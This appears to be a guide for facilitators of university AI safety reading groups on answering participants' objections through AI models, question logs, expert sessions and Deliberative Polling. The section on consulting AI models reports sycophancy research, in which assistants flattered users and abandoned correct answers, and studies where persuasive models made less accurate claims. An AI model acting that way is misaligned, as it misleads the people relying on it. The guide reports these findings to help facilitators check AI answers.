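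AI models' answers are less dependable when they rest on recent news or on what a particular document contains. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in 2025, journalists judged about 3,000 answers that four widely used assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and serious problems with sources in 31%. These rates are probably higher than a facilitator should expect, because models have improved a great deal since then and the questions were not technical. But asking whether recent events have made an objection outdated is asking about the news, and a model that answers from its training data, without searching, may lack information about events as recent as last summer.

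Even a low error rate adds up over a long answer. If each factual claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of being entirely right. Few facilitators will check ten claims, but they can check the one or two that the conclusion depends on.

AISafety.info's chatbot, Stampy, calls for the same caution. According to the site's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, Stampy gives a human-written answer if the site has one, and otherwise searches a curated collection of AI safety texts and has a language model summarise what it finds. The editors warn that it sometimes makes things up and advise readers to check the sources it cites. Checking them will show whether the summary is accurate, but not whether a critic has a good reply, because the collection is made up of AI safety writing.

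#### Answers that follow the asker

A model may also tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised the same argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user asked if they were sure. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even hesitantly, accuracy fell by up to 27 percentage points.

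The same flattery example shows how training on people's ratings could produce this. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. The problem persisted after the models they tested. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its main models because it flattered users too much.

Developers have worked on sycophancy since 2023, so results from that year are a poor guide to how often current models are sycophantic. A facilitator can instead run a small test by giving a model the same objection in two new conversations, calling it convincing in one and weak in the other, and asking how strong it is. If the answers differ, neither deserves much trust.

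In an alignment group, a worried facilitator and a sceptical participant could each consult the same AI model and become more confident in opposite conclusions.

#### Persuasion

Models can change minds on subjects where people are usually stubborn. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a language model talked with 2,190 Americans and argued against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

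A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), is less comforting. It tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims, but the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

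Neither study covered AI risk, and in both the researchers instructed the models to persuade, which differs from a participant asking an ordinary assistant a neutral question. Some chatbots are built to persuade people about AI risk, though. AIGSI × AISGF, a campaign page, advertises "automated x-risk-pilling" by a chatbot that it describes as making valid and rigorous arguments. The chatbot's arguments may well be good, but its makers want users to reach a particular conclusion, so it would be a strange choice for someone who wants to find out whether their objection works. The companies that build general-purpose assistants also have a stake in what people think about AI risk, and it isn't obvious which way that would push the answers.

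If a participant changes their mind after talking to a model, the facilitator can ask which claim changed it, so that the group has a sourced claim to examine instead of a general feeling that the model argued well.

### Asking a model for both sides

The following procedure reduces these problems, though nobody appears to have tested it in a student group. It takes about 20 minutes, so it is better done between meetings.

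1. Use the wording of the objection that the participant agreed to, and attribute it to nobody.
2. Start a new conversation with memory switched off. Some assistants draw on earlier chats, and a facilitator who has spent a term asking one about AI risk has already revealed a view.
3. Ask for the best case on each side, the weakest step in each, and a dated source for every factual claim.
4. Repeat the request in another new conversation with the two sides in the opposite order. Points that appear only once may be less central than they looked.
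5. Open the sources for the claims that matter most. Check that each source exists, that it supports the claim and that nothing newer has replaced it.

For Tom's objection, the request might read: "Some people argue that a company running a dangerous AI system would notice and switch it off. Others disagree. Give the strongest case for each view, name the weakest step in each, and cite a dated source for every factual claim. Don't tell me which side is right."

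The last sentence asks for the best case on both sides instead of a verdict because the verdict is the hardest part of an answer to check. On a technical question, such as a piece of algebra, the facilitator should leave that sentence out and ask for the answer.

Asking an AI model for both sides can make a weak position look as strong as a good one, because a model will write a respectable paragraph for almost any position. Asking for the weakest step in each argument helps, and so does reading the sources, since weak arguments tend to rely on opinion pieces or on sources that don't support them.

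The facilitator should bring the best passage from each side to the next meeting, along with the four elements of a referral, rather than a printout of the conversation with the AI model. Without these, telling a participant to "ask an AI" is like giving them a bare link. The participant might also prefer to ask the model themselves, and the two can then compare the answers they got.

### Courses with an AI tutor

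A few courses now use AI models in their teaching. Lens Academy is a free online course about the danger from superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. Participants read or watch something, then explain it in their own words to an AI tutor, which helps them improve the explanation. They can also practise conversations aloud with an AI model, which marks some of their tests too. They meet weekly in a group led by a person. The first trial had 20 students and lasted seven weeks, and the founders hope to bring the cost of each extra student below $10. In September 2026 the founder, Luc Brinkman, was still inviting volunteers to lead groups, so the AI tutor has not replaced the facilitator.

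This arrangement could take a lot of pressure off facilitators, because participants can settle technical questions during the week and keep the meeting for disputes. In *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, a participant praised the platform for making reading an active process. But this is only one participant's account, and Lens's announcement of the trial doesn't report what the 20 students learned.

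Research on AI tutoring in other subjects suggests that a tutor's design affects how well students learn. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high school students who practised mathematics with or without an AI model. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice, but scored 17% worse after losing access to it than students who had never had it. A version that withheld the answers and gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided this harm. Lens's tutor is more like the second version because it asks for explanations.

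Unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, however, the case for AI risk is disputed. Lens's founders want students to be able to explain why alignment is hard, and they fault other courses because many people finish them unable to do so. The announcement doesn't describe how the tutor or the tests would treat a student who explains the argument perfectly but still rejects it. According to Lens Academy, the six-week introductory course is built around Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues one side throughout. The extra materials may partly make up for this.

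A group considering such a tutor can test it with an objection the group already understands. Turner's objection that training a model with reward doesn't make the model want reward works well. A good tutor will agree that this defeats one version of the argument and explain which version survives. A tutor that treats it as a misunderstanding will probably treat participants' objections the same way.

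Groups without a platform can use the main idea for free. A participant who has looked something up with an AI model can explain it at the next meeting without looking at a screen, while the others ask questions. If the participant can't answer a follow-up question, the group has found a part that still needs an answer.

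## Office hours, guest sessions and a record of open questions

Some questions need an answer from someone who knows the subject. Most universities have people who can explain a training method or how factories adopted electricity, but the question has to reach one of them and the answer has to get back to the participant. The facilitator may forget to ask, or may get an excellent answer and never pass it on.

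### The open-question log

An open-question log is a shared record of unanswered questions, who is pursuing each one, and what they found. A spreadsheet is enough. When Tom's group discussed whether a company could switch off a dangerous AI system, it ended with two open questions. Two weeks later, the entry for one of them might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question, in the asker's words | How long could a model hide dangerous behaviour from the company running it? |
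| Asked by | Tom, group 3, week 4 |
| Claim it bears on | Failure of control |
| What would help | Tests or real incidents that show how long monitoring missed something |
| Who is pursuing it | Priya, a master's student |
| Reply due | Week 6 |
| Reply, with source and date | Still open. In July, UK AISI's staff noticed a problem only when data was already leaving their systems. That is one case, and it sets no upper limit. Priya has written to a PhD student who works on monitoring and will report in week 8. |
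| Does the asker think this answers it? | "No, but it's more than I expected anyone to find." |

The log's one rule is that every entry gets a reply, or an explicit "still open", by the date in the log. Without this rule, facilitators could record objections and then ignore them. Two weeks is a reasonable limit. A "still open" reply has to include what people tried and whether anyone is still trying. "Still open, and nobody is working on it" is acceptable, because Tom can then decide whether to pursue the question himself.

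Facilitators can use the first five minutes of a session to read out each original question and its reply, then ask the person who raised it whether the reply helps. If it doesn't, they add what is missing and send the question back once. If the second reply doesn't help either, they mark the question "still open", since an expert's failure to answer is also worth recording. Replies to questions from the last session go out by email.

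Some participants won't want their names beside their doubts in a document everyone can read. The facilitator can list the question as coming from "someone in group 3" and pass on the reply privately.

A log also helps the next year's facilitators, who will hear many of the same questions. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv's account of Georgia Tech's group in 2024–25, urges other groups to write down how they do things before their student organisers graduate. The log should date each reply, because some will no longer be true when later facilitators read them.

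### How much expert time a term needs

A rough calculation suggests that organisers can ask experts for help without sending them too many questions. Suppose a student group runs five discussion groups for eight weeks, and each session adds two questions to the log. The term then produces 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 questions. If the facilitators resolve 40 by looking them up, and advanced students, such as master's students who took the course last year, resolve another 20, that leaves 20 for experts.

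| Who answers | Questions | Minutes each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitators | 40 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Advanced students | 20 | 20 | 6.7 |
| Experts | 20 | 10 | 3.3 |

These numbers are all assumptions. Under them, students spend six times as long on the log as experts do, and each of the five facilitators looks up one question a week. The experts' 3.3 hours come to 25 minutes a week, which two or three people could share.

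The experts' total time is fairly sensitive to the kind of question. If five of their 20 questions are real disputes that each take an hour to answer fairly, they need 5 × 60 + 15 × 10 = 450 minutes, or 7.5 hours. If facilitators resolve 20 questions instead of 40, and advanced students can't take any more, the experts get 40 questions and need 6.7 hours at ten minutes each. Five groups on the same syllabus will often ask the same questions, which reduces the load.

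Larger programmes need more expert time, but still a feasible amount. Yixiong and Parv's group ran 16 discussion groups over the year, and each met weekly for about six weeks. At two questions a session, that would be about 192 questions. If a quarter of them went to experts, answering those 48 questions at ten minutes each would take eight hours a year.

Somebody has to read the new entries each week and decide who should take each one, because going through everyone in turn would waste time. A question about the penalty term can go straight to a facilitator with a textbook, while a question about how fast companies adopt new technology may need an economist from the start.

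Some student research groups already divide the work in a similar way. The Georgia Tech group struggled to find mentors because no professors were actively interested in AI safety. It then began pairing faculty mentors with experienced student organisers who managed the projects, and had six projects under way that summer. An organiser from the University of Chicago said a similar system had worked well there and didn't take much of the outside mentors' time. This is mildly encouraging, since research projects are harder to supervise than a list of questions.

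### What each format can settle

| Format | Expert's time | Works well for | Works badly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reply | About 10 minutes a question | Technical questions with a known answer | Objections that are easy to misread |
| Office hour | 50 minutes for about five questions | Objections that need some back and forth | People who can't come or don't like asking |
| Guest who co-facilitates | 90 minutes for one group | Finding the step that a participant doubts | Reaching every group |
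| Talk with questions | An hour, plus preparation | Explaining the speaker's own research | Most of the audience's objections |
| Debate | 90 minutes each for two people, plus preparation | Showing where informed people disagree | Showing who is right |

Written replies should be the default because anyone can check them and other groups can reuse them. But if an expert misreads the question, nobody is there to correct them before they finish answering.

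An expert office hour is a scheduled time when someone with research experience answers participants' questions. The 200 minutes in the calculation would fill four office hours of 50 minutes, in weeks two, four, six and eight. No question would then wait more than two weeks, except those from the final session. The organisers should send the questions in advance so the expert can look things up and decline questions they know nothing about. If the person who asked can't come, someone else has to take notes for the log.

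One online reading group on AI safety and philosophy holds something like an office hour in most weeks of its eight-week course. Participants first discuss the readings with a facilitator in groups of six or seven, and can then attend an optional session with a researcher in that week's area. The session may be a Q&A, an open discussion or a structured debate. The organisers deliberately choose readings and speakers that disagree with one another. Holding the discussion first makes sense because participants arrive with questions they have already tried to answer. However, a participant who is losing interest will probably skip an optional session, even one that addresses their objection.

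A guest who co-facilitates hears an objection as the participant first puts it. *AI, AGI, AI Safety*, the plan for a student-run course with two-hour weekly sessions, lists PhD students among its guest facilitators. They may suit this role better than professors, since they know the technical material and were beginners more recently. But one visit to each of five groups takes 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 hours, more than twice the expert time calculated for the whole term. A group might save these visits for the week that produces the most objections, which it can identify from the log after a term or two.

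Guests can also teach how to work on questions that nobody can answer yet. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* mentions workshops with Tamay Besiroglu, who forecasts AI progress, and friendly competitions in rough estimation.

Talks reach the most people but leave little time for questions. If a speaker leaves 20 minutes at the end and each exchange takes three minutes, six or seven people can ask a question, and they are likely to be the most confident people in the room. Organisers can improve on this by giving the speaker three questions from the log beforehand to answer during the talk.

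#### A weekend with researchers

The MIT and Harvard groups combined several of these formats at a residential workshop in March 2026. *Are we cooked?*, a blog post by a student from Carnegie Mellon University, describes three days of talks, small-group discussions and one-to-one conversations with researchers. On the first evening, Ross Nordby of Anthropic had the audience write down how likely they thought AI was to kill at least a billion people in various scenarios, such as under different kinds of regulation. The student found this the most memorable talk of the day. The exercise made people commit to an opinion, though they couldn't learn from it whether their numbers were sensible.

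The conversations seem to have done more, by correcting the student's mistaken idea of what researchers thought. The student arrived believing that the world wouldn't end within five years and that regulating AI might be easier than aligning it. They expected researchers who thought superintelligence was near to reject these views, but learned that many agreed. The student got the impression that some simply thought regulation was unrealistic.

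The student also became more open to the idea that AI might soon automate research, but remained sceptical. In one conversation, someone pointed out that the student kept using phrases such as "true knowledge", which a superintelligent system supposedly couldn't replace. The student began to wonder whether this was an argument or a hope. A written reply probably couldn't have prompted that doubt, because the other person had to hear how the student talked.

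This is one account by somebody who enjoyed the weekend. It took nearly 48 hours, and the student came home with a cold.

### What organisers say about talks and faculty

*AI Safety University Organizing*, the guide based on 13 groups, includes a poll from a workshop for organisers. About 15 people voted on a list of claims, and separately on which ones they wanted to discuss. Four of the results concern talks and faculty:

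| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed | Wanted to discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and panels with good guests help recruit people to fellowships at the start of a semester | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| They improve how the campus sees the group | All | None | None |
| They motivate existing members | 6.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Most groups do too little outreach to faculty | 8 | 3 | 7 |

Organisers evidently value talks more for the group's reputation than for recruitment, so the guide labels as uncertain its overall conclusion that talks are effective. It labels as "very confident" its claim that most large groups do too little outreach to faculty. That is a strong label, given that three of 11 voters rejected the claim and seven people wanted to discuss it.

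The poll didn't measure whether talks help participants get answers, so a group that invites speakers mainly to improve its reputation shouldn't assume that the talks do. A famous speaker who impresses the campus may still be a poor choice for answering a second-year student's doubt about reward models.

Asking about the log could also be an easier way to approach faculty. A professor of reinforcement learning who has no interest in catastrophic risk may still be happy to spend ten minutes explaining an algorithm. Some organisers in the guide similarly suggested attracting graduate students, whom groups find hard to recruit, by offering them a role as a leader or mentor or by asking them to talk about their research.

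### Deliberative Polling

The political scientist James Fishkin devised Deliberative Polling in 1988 to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had time to study it. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have used the method more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. It deals with much the same problem as a guest session, because it brings together people who don't know a subject and experts who disagree about it.

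The standard version takes a weekend:

1. Organisers survey a random sample of the public.
2. They send participants a briefing with the arguments on each side.
3. Participants discuss the issue in small groups. A neutral moderator runs each group, and the group writes questions for the experts.
4. Everyone meets to put the questions to a panel of experts with competing views.
5. Participants privately answer the same survey again.

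Where possible, a control group takes both surveys without attending.

In the health care discussions covered by the *Online Deliberative Polling Facilitator's Guide*, each group of 12 spends about 15 minutes at the end of a discussion agreeing on two questions for a panel of experts. According to the guide, the best questions usually come from a disagreement within the group. The person who first raised a question reads it to the panel, even if they aren't the most educated or influential member, and the facilitator encourages them if they are shy. That person keeps a written copy, and the organisers get another. At least two experts then reply, for about two minutes each.

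The facilitator never gives an opinion, even by facial expression. If a participant gets a fact wrong, the facilitator asks what others think, points to the relevant page of the briefing or suggests it as a question for the experts, rather than correcting it. This is probably too strict for an alignment group, where a facilitator who knows what the penalty term does should explain it. But the rule is useful when a facilitator is stuck on a disputed question, because it gives them a way to respond.

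#### Results

In September 2019, 526 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas at an event called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares them with a control group of 844. Experts with opposing views had checked the briefing, and neutral fact-checkers answered extra questions during the event.

Participants discussed 47 policies, and Republicans and Democrats began far apart on 26 of them. By the end, the parties had moved closer on 22 of the 26, and the researchers found 19 of these changes statistically significant. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to accept fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and the share of Democrats who wanted a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%.

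Some of the effects faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) still found differences in how participants voted a year later, which they attribute to greater political engagement.

Mixed groups with balanced information therefore don't have to drift towards an extreme the way the like-minded groups in Colorado did. But a change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement, and nobody can mark the participants' answers on refugees right or wrong. Alignment groups are also less mixed than a random sample of voters.

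The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has also applied the method to AI. For the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado met in October 2025 to discuss rules for algorithms that make decisions about work, health care and housing. A month later, Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) brought together 503 people in India and the United States to consider how people should use AI agents. Neither event focused on the argument that introductory fellowships teach.

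#### Criticisms

Researchers don't know which part of a deliberative polling weekend changes people's minds. In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders (2012) studied 348 people from across the European Union who discussed immigration and climate change. Their views changed significantly compared with a control group's. Sanders tested five explanations, including greater knowledge, pressure to conform and the influence of the experts and politicians who spoke, and found none satisfactory.

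Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, had half their participants discuss an airport first and revenue-sharing second, and the other half do the reverse. By comparing the two halves partway through, they could separate the effect of the formal discussions from that of the rest of the event. The discussions explained much of the change in views on one issue but not on the other. Fishkin and Siu's paper reports that in earlier polls, people who received only the information hardly changed their views, which is further evidence that facilitators who just send links are unlikely to change students' minds.

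The political scientist Arthur Lupia had asked for this kind of test. In *The problems of deliberative polls*, he also wanted organisers to compare the method with other sources of information, such as newspapers, and to survey people again weeks and months later.

openDemocracy's *Deliberative polling* argues that participants spend too much time writing questions and too little discussing the answers. It also argues that experts should cross-examine one another and that participants should press them with questions, so that vague replies are challenged. The health care guide discourages follow-up questions because they take time that other groups need. Discouraging them seems a weakness, because listeners easily miss it when a speaker smoothly answers a slightly different question.

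#### A version for student groups

Student organisers can copy the way questions reach the panel, even though they can't recruit a random sample or hire fact-checkers. They can also fix the problem with follow-ups, because they have far fewer people.

Five discussion groups each write two questions, for ten in all. Two guests with different views each answer every question for two minutes, which takes 40 minutes. The person who asked then gets two minutes for a follow-up, including the reply, which adds 20 minutes. In a 90-minute meeting, that leaves half an hour for the groups to discuss what they heard, decide which questions the guests answered and put the rest in the log.

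This schedule is tight, and two minutes is too short for a complicated dispute. A more patient group could take five questions and double the time for each. Organisers should choose questions on which their own members disagree, since an advanced student can handle simple factual questions.

### When expert contact goes wrong

If the invited guests all agree, they can settle a dispute without anyone intending it. *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) quotes O'Malley, who helped run a citizens' jury on Ireland's electoral system. In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people question experts and then make a recommendation. The experts all happened to favour keeping the system, and the jury tended to follow them. O'Malley says the organisers hadn't planned this.

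Participants need to know whether the experts agreed because most people in the field do or because of how the organisers chose the guests. The experts may have been right in either case, and people often do well to follow experts who agree. Suppose half of the informed people in a field accept a claim. Three guests chosen at random would all accept it one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125). If the organisers invite people they already know, 90% of whom accept it, all three guests will accept it about 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Participants who see three experts agree can't tell from that alone how the guests were chosen.

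The student at the MIT and Harvard workshop noticed something similar. Speakers came from companies, nonprofits and groups that recruit people into the field, but the student counted only one academic among the second day's speakers, and left thinking that the community paid too little attention to dangers other than superintelligence. A workshop for people who already want to work in AI safety has good reason to choose such speakers, but the choice is harder to justify in an introductory course that claims to test the argument.

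A guest's prestige can also take the place of an answer. A participant asks why a predictor would want anything, a well-known researcher replies that people in the field have thought about this a lot, and everybody nods. The facilitator can catch this when filling in the log, because every reply recorded there has to contain a reason. "Dr Lindqvist isn't convinced by this objection" doesn't give one, and neither does "Dr Lindqvist thinks this is a great objection". If nobody can write down the reason after the session, the question is still open.

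Participants can reasonably take a specialist's word for what a training algorithm does, especially when any other specialist would confirm it. They have less reason to defer on questions where specialists disagree.

Organisers sometimes soften a question before the guest hears it, usually out of politeness. "Isn't your whole field assuming that these systems have goals?" becomes "Could you tell us a bit about goals in AI systems?", and the guest talks about goals without addressing the objection. Merging several questions also tends to remove the sharpest one. The simplest protection is to have participants read out their own words, as in a Deliberative Poll. If a participant would rather not speak, the facilitator reads the wording from the log. An organiser who thinks the wording is rude can ask the participant to change it, but shouldn't do it for them.

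### Inviting an informed critic

A good critic has heard the standard replies and still disagrees. Organisers can look for one among the people who already disagree with them. When the Georgia Tech group ran a role-playing exercise about advanced AI for faculty and staff, it attracted senior professors, who thought the conditions of the game were ridiculous. Yixiong and Parv count the exercise as a success because few other activities had attracted such people. The group could invite one of the professors back to explain that objection.

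The critic's expertise should also match the objection. A labour economist can say a lot about how quickly firms adopt new tools but may know no more than the participants about whether a model would resist being switched off.

Busy people find it easier to accept a specific request than a general invitation to "share your perspective". An invitation might read:

> Dear Dr Osei, I help run a student course on AI safety. In week six we read an argument that AI could speed up AI research before the rest of the economy has time to adapt. Several participants doubt it, and I can't answer their objections. You study how firms adopt new technology, so would you join about 25 of us for 90 minutes on the Thursday of that week? A second guest, who accepts the argument, will take the same questions. I've attached the two pages we read and three questions in the participants' own words. Please tell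 me if you think the reading is a weak version of the argument. We won't record the session, and we aren't hoping to change your mind.

Mentioning the second guest beforehand matters because people generally dislike finding out on arrival that they are in a debate. A critic who is the only guest may instead have to argue alone against 25 students who have spent five weeks on the other side of the argument.

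Both guests need the same reading, questions and timetable. Each then writes half a page on what they believe and their main reason, and checks the other's summary of their view. The participants read both half-pages before the session. This is a small version of the Dallas briefing, and it prevents many misunderstandings. For example, participants who have read that a critic is worried about hackers won't waste ten minutes trying to persuade the critic that misuse is dangerous.

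Participants also need to know which premise the critic denies. Otherwise they tend to ask the critic to defend every kind of scepticism about AI, including kinds the critic considers silly.

During the session, the facilitator stays neutral and asks both guests the same two follow-up questions: which step of the other's argument do you reject, and what evidence would change your mind? These questions give the group answers to look into afterwards, whereas a debate usually rewards the more fluent speaker.

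After the session, somebody writes up what each guest said and sends it to both of them for correction before it goes in the log. Guests are often less careful aloud than in writing, and a critic should be able to recognise their own view in a student group's records. The entry also lists any question that either guest couldn't answer, with a new date and the name of the person who will pursue it.

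## How unanswered objections affect beliefs and attendance

A facilitator who hears fewer objections in week six than in week two may think the course is working. Some participants may have changed their minds, but others may still have the same doubts and no longer mention them, and others may have stopped coming.

The evidence on whether people leave or hide their doubts consists of a few personal accounts, mostly from effective altruism groups. The evidence on whether they change their minds comes from experiments in which people read or heard prepared messages about subjects other than alignment.

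### Who leaves

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* describes two hypothetical students, Alice and Bob, at the first session of an introductory fellowship. Hawking calls the model speculative.

Alice has talked to communists, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and other people with strange ideas. She is an undergraduate and the organisers got their arguments from professors, so she expects to hear some she can't answer, and she suspends judgement. She is unimpressed when she disputes some of the assumptions and the facilitators thank her and carry on regardless, much as they did with Hawking's friend.

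Bob doesn't know what to do with his life, and would secretly like someone to tell him. Accepting the arguments would give him important work and friends who share his values. He isn't sure the arguments are right and doesn't know how he would find out if they were wrong, but he wants them to be right.

Alice loses interest, and organisers who want to recruit committed members spend their time on Bob. He is then more likely to become an organiser and to use the methods that convinced him. Hawking thinks that each group filters out critics only slightly but that the effect compounds.

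Suppose half of all newcomers resemble Alice and half resemble Bob. They can finish the course, then take a more advanced one, then become facilitators. At each stage, 60% of the Alices and 80% of the Bobs continue. About 22% of the Alices (0.6³) and 51% of the Bobs (0.8³) become facilitators. As a result, only about 30% of the new facilitators resemble Alice, even though no single stage looks alarming.

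Real students don't fall neatly into these groups. Someone who is easily convinced may be convinced just as easily by the next club, and some sceptics stay because they enjoy arguing. Hawking also accepts that talking to Bob may be the right choice in a particular case. In AI safety, one person who works on the problem may be worth more than a hundred researchers who find it fairly important.

Dave Banerjee explains in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) why he resigned as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group. A student from another university, whose experience resembles Alice's, replied that they had helped restart a similar club and had intended to lead it, but left because other members were unwilling to engage with criticism of AI safety or question their own beliefs about it. The student had enjoyed everyone's company and had a few productive conversations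 about AI, so unfriendliness doesn't explain the departure.

Organisers rarely hear accounts like this one, because people who leave may give whatever answer ends the conversation soonest. "I got busy" is easier to say than "you seemed more zealous than I was comfortable with," so Hawking expects organisers to hear some reasons much less often than people have them. The Harvard and MIT organisers' explanations for their losses, such as a late start, may be correct, but they are also the kind a polite person would give.

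### How an average can rise when nobody changes their mind

Suppose twelve participants privately estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Six say 5% and six say 40%. By the last session, four of those who said 5% have left, but only one of those who said 40% has.

| | People who say 5% | People who say 40% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 6 | 6 | 22.5% |
| Last session | 2 | 5 | 30% |

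The final mean is (2 × 5 + 5 × 40) / 7 = 30%. An organiser who compares the two means will conclude that the course made people more worried, although every remaining participant gives the same estimate as before. The organiser can see the mistake by checking the initial estimates of these seven people, which also had a mean of 30%.

Departures can even raise the mean while most of the people who stay become less worried. If the five worried people who stayed had each lowered their estimate from 40% to 32%, the final mean would be (2 × 5 + 5 × 32) / 7, or about 24%. That is still higher than 22.5%, even though nobody became more worried.

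Departures alone could also explain the small rise in the University of British Columbia group's average survey score, from 3.41 to 3.69. If the 16 people who answered at the end were all among the 22 who answered at the start, and none of them changed their answer, the six who left must have averaged (22 × 3.41 − 16 × 3.69) / 6, or about 2.7, which is a plausible score for people who lose interest in a course.

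### Doubts that participants hide

The Finnish data scientist who disliked being sent links also took an online introductory course on AI safety. She said little at first but more as the course went on. Her friends in the local group also began to respond more warmly to her views, so a facilitator would probably have counted her as a success.

After each meeting, however, she felt relieved that nobody had noticed anything. She eventually realised that she was taking part as an "AI safety compatible" version of herself. She used the field's slang, referred to things she had read, made relaxed assumptions about what future AI systems could do and talked about safety as something "we" should work on. She hadn't set out to deceive anyone, but she found it hard to have these conversations without behaving this way, and she did learn from them.

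The drawback was that she couldn't easily reach her own intuitions while she was doing it. New arguments changed what the compatible version would say but mostly didn't change her actual opinion. A good answer to her real objection might have made no difference, because she wasn't thinking about that objection when she heard the answer.

She hid her doubts mostly for social reasons. She worried about insulting people who cared about the subject, and she often felt that they were only working out whether she was worth persuading. She thought this impression was probably wrong in most cases, but it still affected what she said.

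Money can add to the pressure. The student who left the other club was confident they could get organiser funding by pretending to prioritise AI safety, but wasn't willing to lie. Banerjee noticed a milder incentive, as people in the movement rewarded him socially when he said he cared about AI safety and asked him to justify himself when he later said he didn't prioritise it. He would like experienced members to also ask newcomers who agree with them for their reasons.

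Hidden doubts also mislead the other participants. Suppose four people in a group of six share an objection and each independently has a 25% chance of mentioning it. In about 32% of such groups (0.75⁴), nobody will mention it, and each of the four may think they are the only one who has it. If someone does mention it and is brushed off, the other three have good reason to be less willing to speak up.

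### Agreeing without being convinced

Some participants sincerely come to believe the conclusion because they trust the people or texts that present it. When a participant's objection goes unanswered and they can't see what is wrong with it themselves, they may assume that somebody cleverer has dealt with it and accept the claim anyway.

Michael Chen's *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes several ways participants may accept conclusions without working through the arguments. Participants may go along with the facilitator because they hesitate to think an argument through for themselves. They may skim the readings and remember only the conclusions. They may even notice that they are confused and still leave believing the conclusion.

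Banerjee says that three months after he got involved in effective altruism, he attended a retreat where almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He didn't understand many of the ideas, so he nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense." He knew he shouldn't change his beliefs too much after each conversation, but he had no time to look up counterarguments and went home convinced. Several months later, after rereading some criticisms of the movement, he decided he had been duped.

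Banerjee then worried that he had done the same to others. In the last week of a fellowship he led, he asked five participants which problem was most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had a background in AI, and he took this as a sign that something had probably gone wrong.

Commenters disagreed, with good reason. One pointed out that two out of five participants choosing AI safety is weak evidence of groupthink. If each participant had a 20% chance of choosing it without any influence from the group, at least two of the five would do so about 26% of the time. Another asked whether people also need a background in climate science before deciding that climate change matters most. Banerjee had suggested that mainstream causes need less justification, but this commenter replied that accepting a cause because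 it is mainstream is also deference, to society at large.

Banerjee suspects that he overestimates how much facilitators influence people. Most of those who become highly engaged may have arrived with a compatible outlook. If so, student groups change fewer minds than they appear to, and more of the agreement among members comes from who joins and who stays.

The person who led the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism offered some evidence from a larger number of cases. When the team declined to support a group, the most common reason, or close to it, was that the organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding them or the important arguments around them. Interviewers checked for this by putting several counterarguments to each applicant. The team's leader gave no numbers, and the applicants were probably more enthusiastic than ordinary participants because they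 wanted to run groups.

Deference can be reasonable. Chen allows that people may do useful work even if they can't defend the whole case for AI safety, and that someone who insists on settling every argument first may end up confused and do nothing. But participants also have to defer to the right people. One of Banerjee's commenters wrote that leading researchers in the movement were often much less certain than the general mood suggested. A participant who adopts a student group's level of confidence may therefore be more confident than the experts they think they are following.

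People can defer to a sceptic in the same way. Members of the Finnish group told the data scientist that they took AI risk less seriously because she knew about machine learning and seemed unconvinced. She considered her own opinion hesitant rambling and was alarmed that others relied on it.

### Objections refuted and objections merely mentioned

In *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990), Allen and colleagues compared three ways of handling objections, using 17 different messages. Messages that raised objections and refuted them were the most persuasive. Those that ignored objections came second, and those that mentioned objections without refuting them came last.

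Daniel O'Keefe found the same order in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. According to *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), refuting objections was more persuasive than ignoring them across 42 studies (a correlation of 0.08). Across another 65 studies, mentioning objections without refuting them was less persuasive than ignoring them (a correlation of 0.05).

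These differences are small. If half of all readers ended up agreeing with a message, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 54% of those who saw the refutation agreed, compared with about 46% of those who saw the one-sided version. That is a difference of about one person in a group of twelve.

Once a participant raises an objection aloud, everyone has heard it, so the facilitator can no longer present a one-sided case and must either refute the objection or leave it unrefuted. O'Keefe's results suggest that leaving it unrefuted makes the facilitator's case slightly less persuasive. The comparison is loose because in a written message the same author supplies both the claim and the objection, whereas a participant who believes the objection may well put it more forcefully. The experiments also didn't test a facilitator who says "I can't answer that, but I'll find out."

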